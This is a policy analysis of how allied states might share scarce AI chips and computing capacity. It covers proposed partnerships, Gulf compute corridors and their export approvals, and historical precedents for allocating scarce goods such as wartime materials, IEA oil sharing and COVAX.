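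The model is the F-35 fighter programme. Allies paid part of its cost and got technology, contracts and places in the delivery queue according to their contributions. Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

The partnership would start with a pilot. Belfield expects buyers to have claimed the current generation of chips already, so the partners would commit in advance to buying the next one. They would build a cluster, train a frontier model and give members access, either through a central service or by sending copies to licensed organisations in each country. If the pilot succeeded, they would repeat it with newer chips and more money. Later the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects, and for a period chipmakers might give it priority when selling their best chips, or even sell them only to the partnership. The last stage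 would be agreements with rival states to monitor one another's AI projects.

That exclusive period would be a stronger form of national allocation than any law now in force, because it could stop every other buyer from getting the newest chips.

Belfield's proposal would mostly drop EuroHPC's link between contributions and votes. Belfield considers unanimity, one vote per state and votes weighted by money, but fears that any of them could cause gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. The US government would therefore make the main decisions after consulting the other states. Allies could bargain before joining and leave if they were unhappy. They would have some leverage because the United States needs their companies, such as TSMC in Taiwan and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. Belfield doubts they could use it fully, since several depend on American military protection.

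Belfield ranks the partnership ahead of purely private or purely American projects on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and two other qualities, but second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one author's judgements, and the partnership would be more legitimate only if allies had real influence, which the voting arrangement makes doubtful.

Belfield's size estimate has held up better than the argument based on it. Belfield suggested that a 2030 training run of 10²⁹ operations would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. The arithmetic is sound, since such a run needs about 29 million H100s at the 100-day rate used above. If one generation of 1.5 million GPUs at the 4.25-gigawatt Ohio campus were only as fast as B200s, they would have the computing power of about 3.4 million H100s, and NVIDIA's newer chips are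 several times faster.

Washington needs allied money much less than Belfield assumed. He thought only the biggest companies could afford such a cluster, and that even they would be "betting the company", but the hyperscalers already invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and OpenAI will have the Ohio campus with NVIDIA's financial backing. Washington may still want allied factories, researchers and electricity, or a project that rivals find less threatening, but an ally that can offer only money has a weaker claim to a place.

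### American machines for Britain and Australia

A more modest proposal would share machines that the American government is already getting. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, aims to join the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI research. In March 2026 an article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy publication, argued that Australia and Britain, America's partners in the AUKUS security pact, should gain access to the mission's computers. The pact is best known for nuclear submarines but also covers joint work on AI.

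This would provide time on American machines without shared ownership or the need to train across oceans. Even a small share of that time could matter. Five percent of the 100,000-GPU machine announced for Argonne would have the computing power of about 11,000 H100s, roughly twice that of Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI machine.

Scientists anywhere can already apply for time on the Energy Department's largest computers through INCITE, a programme for research they intend to publish. AUKUS access would help most with secret work that an open competition can't handle, such as designing materials for submarines. The partners already exchange very sensitive military information, so security would be a smaller obstacle for them than for a pool of 38 states.

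Deciding whose work would wait is harder, because American laboratories want the same GPUs and Britain and Australia would not have paid for them. A EuroHPC-style formula would solve this by letting the two countries buy a fixed percentage of a new machine before the Energy Department orders it. Without such a purchase, a British project would depend on American officials ranking it above an American one each time it applied.

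## Compute corridors: linking one country's chips to another's land and power

If British scientists get time on an American supercomputer, the chips stay in the United States. Since 2025 Washington has put more effort into sending chips abroad, to countries that offer land, electricity and money. The largest example is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, slightly more than that of the Ohio campus where OpenAI will be the tenant.

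"Compute corridor" is a loose term, and people also use "corridor" for cable routes and industrial zones. A useful working definition is an agreement among states that ties one state's chip supply to sites, power and network links in others, on agreed terms of access. The supplier state controls chip exports, and the host state is where the chips run.

### The parts of a corridor

The supplier state contributes export permission, which can be a licence for each shipment, a total quantity of chips approved for several years, or a list of buyers who need no licence. The host contributes a site with building permits and enough electricity to run it day and night.

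The cables connecting a site to its users need little capacity if the site answers questions in text. A token is about four bytes, so a million people each receiving 100 tokens a second would need about 3.2 gigabits per second, or perhaps ten times that with encryption and other overhead. A modern undersea cable can carry hundreds of terabits per second, so it can make sense to run chips beside cheap power and send the answers abroad. But cables break. In September 2025, cable damage in the Red Sea slowed Microsoft cloud traffic passing through the Middle East.

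A corridor also needs an operator, whose staff control which customers can log in. The legal terms cover who may inspect the site, what checks the operator makes on customers, and which country's courts can demand the data.

The last part is the division of capacity between supplier and host, which can be misleading if it counts only ownership, because the host's share of the chips may be quite different from its share of the computing. For example, an agreement might reserve a fifth of the chips for a local company, which then rents them to an American customer, while an American cloud company next door sells time to a local hospital.

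### The Emirates: a large promise and a short list of buyers

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, under a new technology framework between the two governments. The first phase is a 1-gigawatt data centre. G42, the Emirates' leading AI company, heads a consortium with American partners. Reuters reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that a preliminary deal would let the country import 500,000 of NVIDIA's best chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them and American companies the rest. The Emirates also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home.

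The US approved exports in much smaller amounts. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had brought in the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an NVIDIA chip from 2020, and had licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. Those 60,400 equal about 5,000 GB300s in total processing performance (TPP). The same month, the Commerce Department let G42 buy up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent if it met security and reporting requirements.

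The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) ended the licence requirement for advanced chips for Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, on 10 July 2026. The exemption also covers G42, a related company, Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other buyers still need a licence but can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on each request. State-owned corporations do not count as government agencies, although BIS intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

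The rule contains no chip numbers, neither the 500,000 a year nor G42's one-fifth share, so an approved company can import as many chips as NVIDIA will sell it. This makes the rule more generous than a quota, but it also means that the rule does not enforce the reported split between American and Emirati companies.

G42's position is the least secure. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In the rule, BIS anticipates that both may become American companies by then. If they do not, they will have to apply again. If G42 does become American, the host's share of the chips will belong, at least formally, to a company from the supplier state.

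The same rule made it easier to export military equipment and satellites. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) connected the rule to the Emirates' growing role in American strategy toward Iran, and the rule itself cites the country's help during a recent American military operation. Chip access was evidently part of a wider bargain between military partners, so the Emirates' access is weak evidence of what a country with only cheap electricity could obtain.

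On 8 December 2026, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that builders had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and that commissioning was beginning. Two hundred megawatts can power roughly 70,000 to 100,000 GPUs. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* had reported that the first phase should be operating before the end of the year, now about three weeks away. The remaining 4.8 gigawatts will be much harder. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now.

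### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

The large Saudi numbers are mostly purchasing plans. In November 2025 Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company, said it would deploy up to 600,000 NVIDIA chips over three years, some of them in American data centres. That month Commerce approved up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent, about 6 percent of the plan. G42 was approved for the same amount on similar conditions. Humain also announced a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI, so part of the Saudi capacity will serve an American company, but the two governments did not publish a formula for dividing that capacity.

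Qatar's agreement is much more explicit. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (23 November 2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. The security terms cover physical access, remote access and checks on customers, and BIS will monitor compliance.

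| Host state | Promised or planned | Approved for export | Known deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates | 500,000 a year, according to Reuters, with a fifth for G42 | 35,000 GB300s for G42 in 2025, then no numerical limit for listed buyers | 21,500 A100-equivalents for Microsoft by November 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 600,000 for Humain, partly in the United States | 35,000 GB300s for Humain in 2025 | No public total |
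| Qatar | Up to 300,000 through 2028, a third for QAI | The same figure, as a ceiling | None reported |

If Qatar's chips are as fast as B200s, 300,000 of them would equal about 680,000 H100s, compared with 600,000 in EuroHPC's preliminary figures for seven gigafactories at full scale. QAI's one-third share alone would be over four times the three-year ceiling that Biden's Framework set for an ordinary middle-tier country. But Qatar would still have to join the queue for NVIDIA's chips, and it would need about 840 megawatts to run all 300,000.

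The Gulf states also depend on NVIDIA as a company. When Jensen Huang's resignation threw the chipmaker into turmoil, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) described the region's plans as a huge bet on it. Huang soon returned. Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reported that NVIDIA's first major deal after his return was also in the Middle East, with its partners planning to use more than 200,000 GPUs in Israel by 2030.

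### A proposal to join the Gulf's machines

The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have each negotiated separately with Washington. The Middle East Institute in Washington proposes that they and the other three members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain) eventually join their data centres into one network. Each state would first build quickly on its own, because waiting for all six to agree would waste time. They would then connect their electricity grids, align their rules and share computing capacity. Under a formal compact with the United States, they would exchange energy and capital for dependable access to American chips and technical staff.

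MEI estimates that the region could account for 5 to 10 percent of the world's new AI GPUs over the next decade. A rough calculation suggests the region could supply the electricity. Epoch AI expects AI data centres to need more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Five to 10 percent of 100 gigawatts, running all year, is 44 to 88 terawatt-hours. That equals 6 to 12 percent of the roughly 756 terawatt-hours that MEI says the Gulf states generated in 2023. This is a large share, but smaller than the quarter of the Emirates' electricity output that the Abu Dhabi campus alone could require.

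The longer each state builds under its own deal, though, the more agreements the six would have to reopen to create a common pool. A Kuwaiti university that wanted time on QAI's machines would have to pass the customer checks in Qatar's agreement, and time on G42's machines would come under whatever terms G42 has accepted. The six would probably need a compact with Washington before they build the network, or at least before most of the chips arrive.

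### Pax Silica and the Luzon hub

The United States has also brought many of its partners into a looser initiative called Pax Silica, which began in December 2025 and aims to strengthen supply chains for chips, critical minerals and energy. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Britain and Israel were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar and the Emirates followed in January 2026, India in February and the Philippines in April.

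On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds* (2026) reported that the declaration sets out a common understanding of which technologies and infrastructure need protection. The declaration also proposes five working groups, on policy frameworks, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience.

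Pax Silica's declared aims and working groups do not allocate compute to members, whether as a number of chips, a share of a machine or a place in a queue. Qatar's chips came from a separate agreement with the Commerce Department eight days after the San Francisco signing. Singapore is stronger evidence that membership does not guarantee access to chips, because BIS added it to the countries whose buyers need a licence in November 2026 even though it was one of the first signatories. Members still have to negotiate for chips, though membership may earn them some goodwill when they do.

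The initiative's best-known project is a planned industrial hub on the Philippine island of Luzon. It would cover 1,620 hectares of New Clark City, north of Manila, and house AI, chip, mineral-processing and manufacturing businesses, according to Hilotin's *Pax Silica*. The site is part of the Luzon Economic Corridor, a plan to connect ports and industrial areas by rail and road that the United States, Japan and the Philippines announced in 2024. By September, *Marcos Jr. woos tech investors for Luzon Economic Corridor* (Lopez, 2026) described Pax Silica as a central component of the corridor.

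The critical policy brief *Pax Silica and the Cost of “Progress”* (2026) lists land, workers, minerals, water and energy as what the Philippines would provide. In return, the country hopes for factories and jobs. No published term promises it accelerators or computing time, so the hub is a corridor in the older, industrial sense. Its factories might one day ease a shortage of parts, which would help every buyer of AI hardware, but they would not give Filipino researchers any better access to GPUs.

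Even the factories are uncertain. In late September the government was still courting American, South Korean, Singaporean and Taiwanese investors, Hilotin reported in *Apple, Nvidia, TSMC on Philippines wish list*. Liu (2026), in *The bill for Manila’s Pax Silica ‘development’ is far from settled*, relays an AFP report that about 1,000 indigenous Aeta people living in the project area face displacement. Liu writes for a Chinese state-run newspaper with an interest in the project's failure, but the South China Morning Post also covered the affected communities' objections in July, in Beltran (2026), *Philippines’ Pax Silica AI hub plan slammed for mineral ‘plunder’*. Liu also cites an estimate that the hub would need 3 gigawatts of power, roughly a fifth of the Luzon grid's peak demand in 2024. With electricity that short, the Philippines would find it hard to add large data centres as well.

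### What a year's delay costs

The financial model in *The Compute Coalition* most clearly explains why companies choose one host country over another. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the same hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. For each country, they estimated the centre's costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years, plus its resale value at the end.

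In the American case, the data centre is worth about $10 billion, and each year of delay reduces that by about $550 million. Doubling electricity prices would cost less, at $441 million. Losing typical state tax breaks would cost $338 million, and a moderate tariff on servers would cost $172 million.

Most of the loss from delay comes from discounting. The model treats money that arrives a year later as worth about 6 percent less, after inflation. Postponing the whole project by one year therefore reduces its value by

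1 − 1/1.06 = 5.7 percent

or about $570 million, very close to the model's result. The owner does not lose a year of sales but makes them a year later. This figure suits a hyperscaler that pays from its own cash, as the model assumes. A neocloud whose money cost 12 percent would lose nearly 11 percent of the project's value each year by the same arithmetic.

In a shortage, a discount rate may well understate the cost of delay because it does not capture the competitive advantage of opening sooner, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe. A company that opens late can miss the period when rents are highest, and its rivals have a year to train better models and sign up customers.

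| Country | Estimated time to power |
|---|---|
| Emirates | 22 months |
| United States | 24 months |
| Britain | 34 months |
| South Korea | 40 months |
| Germany | 42 months |

The estimates for most of the other countries are between two and three years. Each is the average of two timelines, one for a project that starts on its own gas generators and one for a project that waits for the grid. In the United States, these take 18 and 30 months respectively. The estimates are judgements based on a few comparable projects, and the researchers have moderate to low confidence in the ones for countries outside the United States. The timelines start when a company announces a project or begins building, so they exclude earlier work on land and permits.

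Nineteen months after it was announced, the Abu Dhabi campus has finished buildings but is only beginning to commission them, so 22 months looks about right, even with a war during that time.

The speed ranking is less reliable as a ranking of profits because the model assumes that a data centre earns the same revenue everywhere. A 5 percent rise in revenue adds 8.5 percent to the project's value, as much as opening a year and a half earlier. The researchers compared actual cloud prices and found most of the countries within 10 percent of one another, with South Korea 23 percent higher. If South Korean customers paid that much more for all computing time, the country's slow grid would hardly matter to investors. Those prices cover short-term rental of older chips, so they do not prove that a data centre in Seoul would be more profitable than one in Abu Dhabi, but price differences could easily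 outweigh the Emirates' 3.5 percent lead over the United States.

The other main assumptions are that chips rent for $10 an hour at first, are busy 70 percent of the time, and need replacing every four years at similar cost and profit. The inputs do not include export permission. This matters little in Germany, where an ordinary buyer needs no licence, but a developer in the Gulf could finish a building on time and still have to wait for a US export licence.

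### War and the Gulf sites

The basic model also leaves out war. In March 2026 Iran struck two AWS data centres in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The Iranian military has publicly threatened the OpenAI project on the Abu Dhabi campus. The war disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which handle building materials, and some developers changed their rules on working at the site.

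Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested two scenarios for the Emirates:

| | No war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added delay | None | 6 months | 12 months |
| Increase in construction costs, excluding computers | None | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Returns compared with the United States | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

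The Emirates rank sixth of the ten countries in the long-war scenario, which combines a delay of less than 18 months with expensive insurance and construction. In a separate test of an 18-month delay with no other costs, they rank fourth. The shorter delay with added costs therefore hurts their ranking more than the longer delay alone.

The assumption about insurance is the most open to doubt. One estimate in the same study is that the price of cover in the Gulf rose to $5 million per $100 million insured after the fighting began, which is 19 times the earlier price and five times the rate in the long-war scenario. An owner who had to pay that rate on the whole site for several years would do far worse than the table suggests, though owners might insure only part of a site or go without.

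Companies have kept building. NVIDIA executive Ruth Berry said in October that the company's plans for the region had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Because NVIDIA has an interest in selling chips there, the completed buildings in Abu Dhabi and the Qatari agreement are better evidence that the war has not driven investors away. But both projects have government backing, and a private developer might be more cautious.

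### A coalition of democracies, or the Gulf

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that the United States should work with Gulf states, but that other democracies should host most of the capacity it needs abroad. They argue that the country can't build everything at home because the grid is short of capacity, local opposition is growing, and some foreign customers need machines nearby. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has wind and a cool climate, and Australia has sun. Spreading the sites would also make each one a less attractive target and place a smaller burden on voters in each country.

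The proposed coalition would be a loose network with no central institution. Members could approve one another's investments faster, agree on testing rules and share safety research. Washington could also give members preferential access to chips, as Biden's Framework did, but it would negotiate the terms with them.

The case for the Gulf rests on speed and money. An Emirati official can tell a state-owned utility to connect a data centre first, while a developer in Germany may wait years for a connection. MEI adds that Gulf investment funds can pay for enormous projects, and that Huawei will try to supply the region if American companies do not. MEI sees the Gulf states' existing ties to China as a reason to bind the region to American technology quickly, while the Carnegie researchers see them as a reason not to put too much of that technology there.

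The model ranks the Emirates first and Germany last, which supports building in the Gulf more than in the coalition. The case for the coalition is political. Building in the Gulf could help authoritarian governments with surveillance, the region is vulnerable, and a host gains influence over how companies use AI. These are serious reasons, but companies will not consider most of them when deciding where to build, so governments would have to change the incentives.

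Faster permits would achieve part of this. The OpenAI campus in Abilene, Texas, turned on its first 147 megawatts after 13 months, so a democracy can build faster than the Emirates when its rules allow it. But an agreement among allies could not speed up work on the German grid, which the German government could fix on its own if it were willing.

Chips are the harder problem because, while they remain scarce, every GPU that an American company installs in Qatar is one it can't install in Finland, even if both sites are ready. Phillips-Robins and colleagues generally warn officials against directing supply, but preferential export rules would direct it towards some countries' sites over others. The November 2026 rules already do this to some extent, since most European buyers need no licence while most Gulf buyers do. But a negotiated exception can quickly outweigh a general preference, as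 the 300,000-chip agreement with Qatar shows.

### Distance to users and control over data

An American company with a site in Abu Dhabi can sell to customers on several continents. Light travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond, so the distance to a customer sets a minimum delay between a question and its answer.

| Route | Distance in a straight line | Shortest possible round trip |
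|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi to Mumbai | 2,000 km | 20 milliseconds |
| Abu Dhabi to Frankfurt | 4,800 km | 48 milliseconds |
| Virginia to Frankfurt | 6,500 km | 65 milliseconds |
| Abu Dhabi to Tokyo | 8,100 km | 81 milliseconds |
| Abu Dhabi to Sydney | 12,000 km | 120 milliseconds |

Real cables take longer routes and network equipment adds delay, so actual times can be 1.5 to 2 times as long. The extra delay makes no difference for most current uses, because a chatbot takes seconds to write an answer and an agent may work on a piece of software for hours. Distance also matters little in training if all the chips are at one site.

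The delay caused by distance matters more in speech. People usually reply to each other within about a fifth of a second, so someone using live translation in Tokyo would notice the delay if the model ran in Abu Dhabi. A factory robot or self-driving car may have even less time to react. Engineers can put a small model in the machine itself, but a task that needs a large model requires a data centre fairly close by. These uses are still a small part of demand, so although distance is a reason to build some local capacity for the future, it is a weak argument for building all of it locally now.

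For a hospital or a ministry, the law often matters more than network delay. If a country requires patient records to stay within its borders, its hospitals cannot process them at a site in Abu Dhabi, however fast the connection. A government can also tax a data centre in its own country and require it to work with local companies, which it cannot do with a site abroad.

A country does not necessarily control the data centers on its soil. American law can require an American cloud company to hand over data it holds in Frankfurt, and the models the company runs there need regular updates from the United States. A German ministry that used the same company's site in Abu Dhabi would be subject to two foreign governments instead of one.

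Some governments have tried to separate a data centre's location from the law that applies inside it. Estonia keeps copies of important state records in a data centre in Luxembourg, under an agreement that protects the site much like an embassy. In 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let other countries' laws apply to certain data centres on its soil. Such terms could make a corridor's distant site acceptable for more kinds of work, provided the customer trusts the host to honour the terms and the operator is not bound by a third country's law.

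## Dividing a shared supply in a shortage: formulas and precedents

The ceilings in Qatar's agreement with the United States do not determine who goes short if NVIDIA cannot deliver enough chips to reach them. Any group of states that shares a supply faces this problem, and allies have faced it before with tin, rubber, copper, oil and vaccines.

### Four ways to split 80,000 chips

Suppose three states expect 100,000 chips between them and receive 80,000. One is an established AI power, one is poorer, and one is a newcomer with money and cheap electricity.

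| | Established state | Poorer state | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips expected | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Chips already in use | 120,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of contributions to the pool | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| Share of total need, in officials' judgement | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Chips it would buy at $40,000 each | 50,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |

At the ordinary price of $30,000, each state would buy all the chips it expected. In the auction, every winner pays the lowest accepted bid, which is $40,000.

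| Rule | Established state | Poorer state | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | 48,000 | 24,000 | 8,000 |
| Contribution | 44,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| Assessed need | 36,000 | 28,000 | 16,000 |
| Auction | 50,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |

The established state does best in the auction, the poorer state under assessed need, and the newcomer gets its full order only if the rule counts contributions. Governments will find it much easier to agree on a rule before a shortage begins, because once it has begun, each knows which rule favours it.

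The auction also raises $800 million more than selling the chips at the ordinary price would. If the partners return that money in proportion to need, the poorer state gets $280 million. It paid $150 million extra for its 15,000 chips, so it comes out $130 million ahead. It would end up with the same number of chips and the same gain if it received 28,000 chips under the need rule and sold 13,000 of them at a profit of $10,000 each. An auction with refunds therefore has the same result as dividing the chips by formula and allowing resale, and the partners still have to agree on the formula.

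A state can manipulate each of these rules. Under the past-use rule, it can run pointless jobs before usage is measured. If the newcomer raised its recorded use from 20,000 chips to 40,000, its allocation would rise from 8,000 to about 14,500. Under the contribution rule, cash is hard to exaggerate, which helps EuroHPC because it allocates machine time according to money paid. Land and electricity are easier to overvalue. If the newcomer contributed only electricity and persuaded its partners to value it at twice its true worth, its share would rise to 40 percent, or 32,000 chips, which is more than it ordered.

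Need is the easiest measure to inflate. If the established state doubled its claim and the others stayed honest, it would get almost 50,000 chips instead of 36,000. If all three doubled their claims, each would get the same share as if all had been honest, but a state that stayed honest while the others doubled theirs would get less.

In an auction, a large buyer can gain by asking for fewer chips than it wants. If the established state bid for only 30,000 chips, the other two could buy all they wanted, and the price would be $30,000 per chip. The established state would pay $900 million instead of $2 billion. Bidding honestly would be better only if the 20,000 chips it gave up were worth more than $55,000 each to it.

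### The combined boards of the Second World War

Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Raw Materials Board on 26 January 1942, with one American and one British member, according to the board's first annual report, *Combined Raw Materials Board* (1943). Boards for shipping, food and industrial production began the same year, and Canada joined two of the four. Roosevelt's statement creating the food board covered supply and allocation in any part of the world, but that board's duty was to investigate and draw up plans, and it could not order anyone to carry them out.

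The boards judged each claim mainly by how much granting it would help the war effort, and they had no single formula. A sympathetic account in the Virginia Quarterly Review, written in about 1945, describes how specialists in each commodity collected the figures and proposed a division. The senior negotiators stepped in only when the specialists could not agree, and national agencies then carried out the decision.

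When Japan captured Malaya, the Allies lost most of their tin. Through the boards, they developed new supplies in Bolivia, built a smelter in Texas and divided the ore among their remaining smelters. The war programme never had to stop for lack of tin. This success came partly from finding more tin and partly from sharing it. The partners were not equal, and American officials got what they seriously wanted from abroad.

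The raw materials and production boards closed at the end of 1945. The food board continued because many foods were still scarce, according to the US State Department's *Work of the Combined Food Board, the Combined Raw Materials Board*. Separate committees kept allocating a few other goods, and their record shows that the system had depended heavily on the war.

The rubber committee based each country's allowance of natural rubber on its pre-war imports and expected the United States to make up the rest with synthetic rubber. But the U.S. government had lifted its domestic controls, American factories used more, and in the third quarter of 1946 the government stopped further export sales. The higher prices that governments had agreed in June to pay for natural rubber ended the shortage by bringing in so much from Malaya that the committee could approve every request for the last quarter.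 It closed in December.

The hides committee had eleven governments and a relief agency as members. It started with each country's pre-war consumption minus its current production, but many members lacked the statistics for this calculation, and they never agreed on a common formula. For months the chairman had to set allocations without unanimous consent. Sellers expected price controls to end, so they held back their hides. By June 1946 supplies had almost stopped, and the members dissolved the committee.

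### The International Materials Conference

The Korean War brought new shortages, and in February 1951 Western governments opened the International Materials Conference in Washington. A New Zealand newspaper article, *The International Materials Conference*, reported that it had 27 participating countries and seven committees, each with about a dozen leading producers and consumers of the materials it covered. The committee for copper, zinc and lead first sent governments a questionnaire on their expected needs and production, according to a statement in Hansard (1951), the record of the British parliament.

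For metals, the conference recognised three kinds of need: defence, strategic stockpiles and essential civilian use. It then recommended a share for each country, and governments carried out the plans themselves. *International Materials conference* (1954), a summary in the journal International Organization, quotes the conference's first report, which called the plans and their "prompt acceptance" by governments its major accomplishment. This is evidence that governments could agree on a division, but weaker evidence that the metal went where it was most useful, particularly since a country could claim copper to stockpile.

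Even small countries had a specific allocation. JTA's *International Materials Conference Allocates Copper for Israel* (1952) reported that Israel's share for the second quarter of 1952 was 100 tons of copper and 100 tons of zinc. But an allocation did not guarantee supply. According to Hansard, Britain was allocated 91,960 tons of copper for the last quarter of 1951, but officials expected to have only 83,900 tons available to use, about 9 percent less.

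Committees stopped allocating as shortages eased. In November 1952 the conference was still dividing copper, sulphur, tungsten, molybdenum, nickel and cobalt, a British minister told parliament (Hansard, 1952), but some of its committees were ending. The conference itself ended in 1953. It avoided the fate of the hides committee partly because it handled each material separately and could drop one without arguing over the rest.

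### The oil-sharing formula of 1974

The most precise precedent came after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Sixteen oil-consuming countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) and wrote a sharing system into its treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*. The system starts when the members as a group lose, or expect to lose, oil equal to 7 percent of their normal consumption. Every member must then cut consumption by 7 percent, or by 10 percent if the loss reaches 12 percent. Members cover the remaining gap from emergency stocks, and the treaty gives each of them

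supply right = permitted consumption − share of the stock drawdown

A member with more oil than its supply right must give up the excess, and a member with less receives the difference. A country's share of the drawdown depends on the reserves it must hold, currently 90 days of net imports.

Suppose two countries each use 50 units of oil a day. One produces half its oil, and the other imports all of its oil. A war cuts the second country's imports by 10 units, which is 10 percent of the two countries' combined consumption.

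| | Half-importer | Full importer |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted consumption, after a 7 percent cut | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Share of the stock drawdown | 1 | 2 |
| Supply right | 45.5 | 44.5 |
| Oil it has after the disruption | 50 | 40 |
| Transfer | Gives 4.5 | Receives 4.5 |

The two countries are allowed to consume 93 units between them but have only 90, so the other 3 must come from stocks. The country that imports its whole supply provides two thirds of that because it imports twice as much as the other. Each country ends up consuming 46.5 units, even though the whole loss fell on one of them.

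If only one country loses oil, it absorbs the first 7 percent itself, and the others supply the rest in proportion to their consumption. Buyers pay the going commercial price for oil they receive.

The founders also made the system hard to block. Once the IEA's staff find that a loss has reached the trigger, committees have about eight days to review the finding. Sharing then goes ahead within 15 days unless members vote by a special majority to stop, limit or reschedule it. To guard against cheating, officials calculate a member's rights as if it had met its duties to build up stocks and cut demand, according to the IEA's own history from the mid-1990s. A country that ignores those duties therefore gets no extra oil.

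Yet members had never used the formula. Sweden formally asked for it in 1979, after some countries had individually lost more than 7 percent, but the other members found another solution. The US Department of Energy's *Voluntary Agreement and Plan of Action to Implement the International Energy Program* (1998) confirms that nobody had triggered it by then, and that members had agreed in 1995 to consider releasing stocks first. IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six collective actions up to March 2026, and in each, members put emergency oil on the market instead of assigning it to particular countries.

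The last of the six is the most revealing because the shock was so large. The Iran war closed most of the Strait of Hormuz and by May had stopped more than 14 million barrels a day of Gulf production, according to Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace* (2026). That is well over a tenth of world supply. On 11 March, the IEA (2026) announced that its 32 members would release 400 million barrels, each on a timetable that suited it. In the IEA's (2026) country-by-country list, pledges total 426 million barrels, including 172.2 million from the United States, 79.8 million from Japan and 0.3 million from Estonia.

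Governments had a treaty formula for dividing oil but chose to add supply and let prices determine who bought it. This was only partly successful. *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) reported that in October, 100 million barrels were still to come and diesel prices had reached records in many countries. The IEA attributes some of the success to private companies that ran down their own stocks as prices rose, Gulf producers that found other routes, and a surge in American exports. The treaty still mattered because it required members to hold reserves, which helped ensure that they had oil to release.

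### Vaccines in 2020 and 2021

COVAX, the common pool for Covid vaccines, began in 2020 under the World Health Organization and two international vaccine partnerships, Gavi and CEPI. Under its allocation rule, countries would receive doses roughly in proportion to population until they could vaccinate 20 percent of their people, and later doses would depend more on need.

COVAX had a formula for dividing vaccines but was short of supply. Rich governments had signed their own contracts with manufacturers, often before COVAX had the money to compete, and those contracts took much of the early output. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and when infections surged in India in spring 2021, India's government held back exports for most of the rest of the year. COVAX had aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than 1 billion. A pool of chips would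 be similarly vulnerable to shortages if its members kept placing larger orders of their own with NVIDIA.

### What carries over to chips

Oil from 1990 is still as useful as it was then, but a chip from 2022 is already a poor substitute for a new one. If owners replace chips every four years, as the Carnegie study's financial model assumes, a warehouse of 20,000 chips costing $600 million would lose about $150 million in value each year. Governments would do better to keep a reserve of chips that are already in use. They could pay operators to run jobs that can stop at short notice, such as experiments with no deadline, and take over the machines in an emergency. The three states in the example already run 200,000 chips, so a tenth of the time on those chips would make up for the missing 20,000, or a fifth if the missing chips were twice as fast.

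Past use is also a worse guide for chips than it was for oil or rubber, because demand for chips changes quickly. Oil consumption usually changes by a few percent a year, so last year's figures are a fair measure of what a country needs, but NVIDIA's customers wanted about twice as much for 2027 as for 2026. A formula based on old figures would leave the newcomer with 8,000 chips mainly because it had started late.

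The hides committee failed partly for lack of statistics, but AI chips have so few makers that a chip committee could get most of its figures from NVIDIA and a few cloud companies. Those companies would need legal protection to share the figures. Congress gave American oil companies a limited defence against antitrust and breach-of-contract claims when they helped the IEA plan its sharing system. The defence did not cover stock releases until 1998, so during the 1990–91 Gulf crisis the IEA could not ask American companies for their views on its release plan.

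The US Code's *International oil allocations* allows oil exports to partner countries despite certain other limits, but only once the treaty's members have activated its allocation formula. A chip agreement would need a similar exception to export licensing rules and rules that put domestic buyers first.

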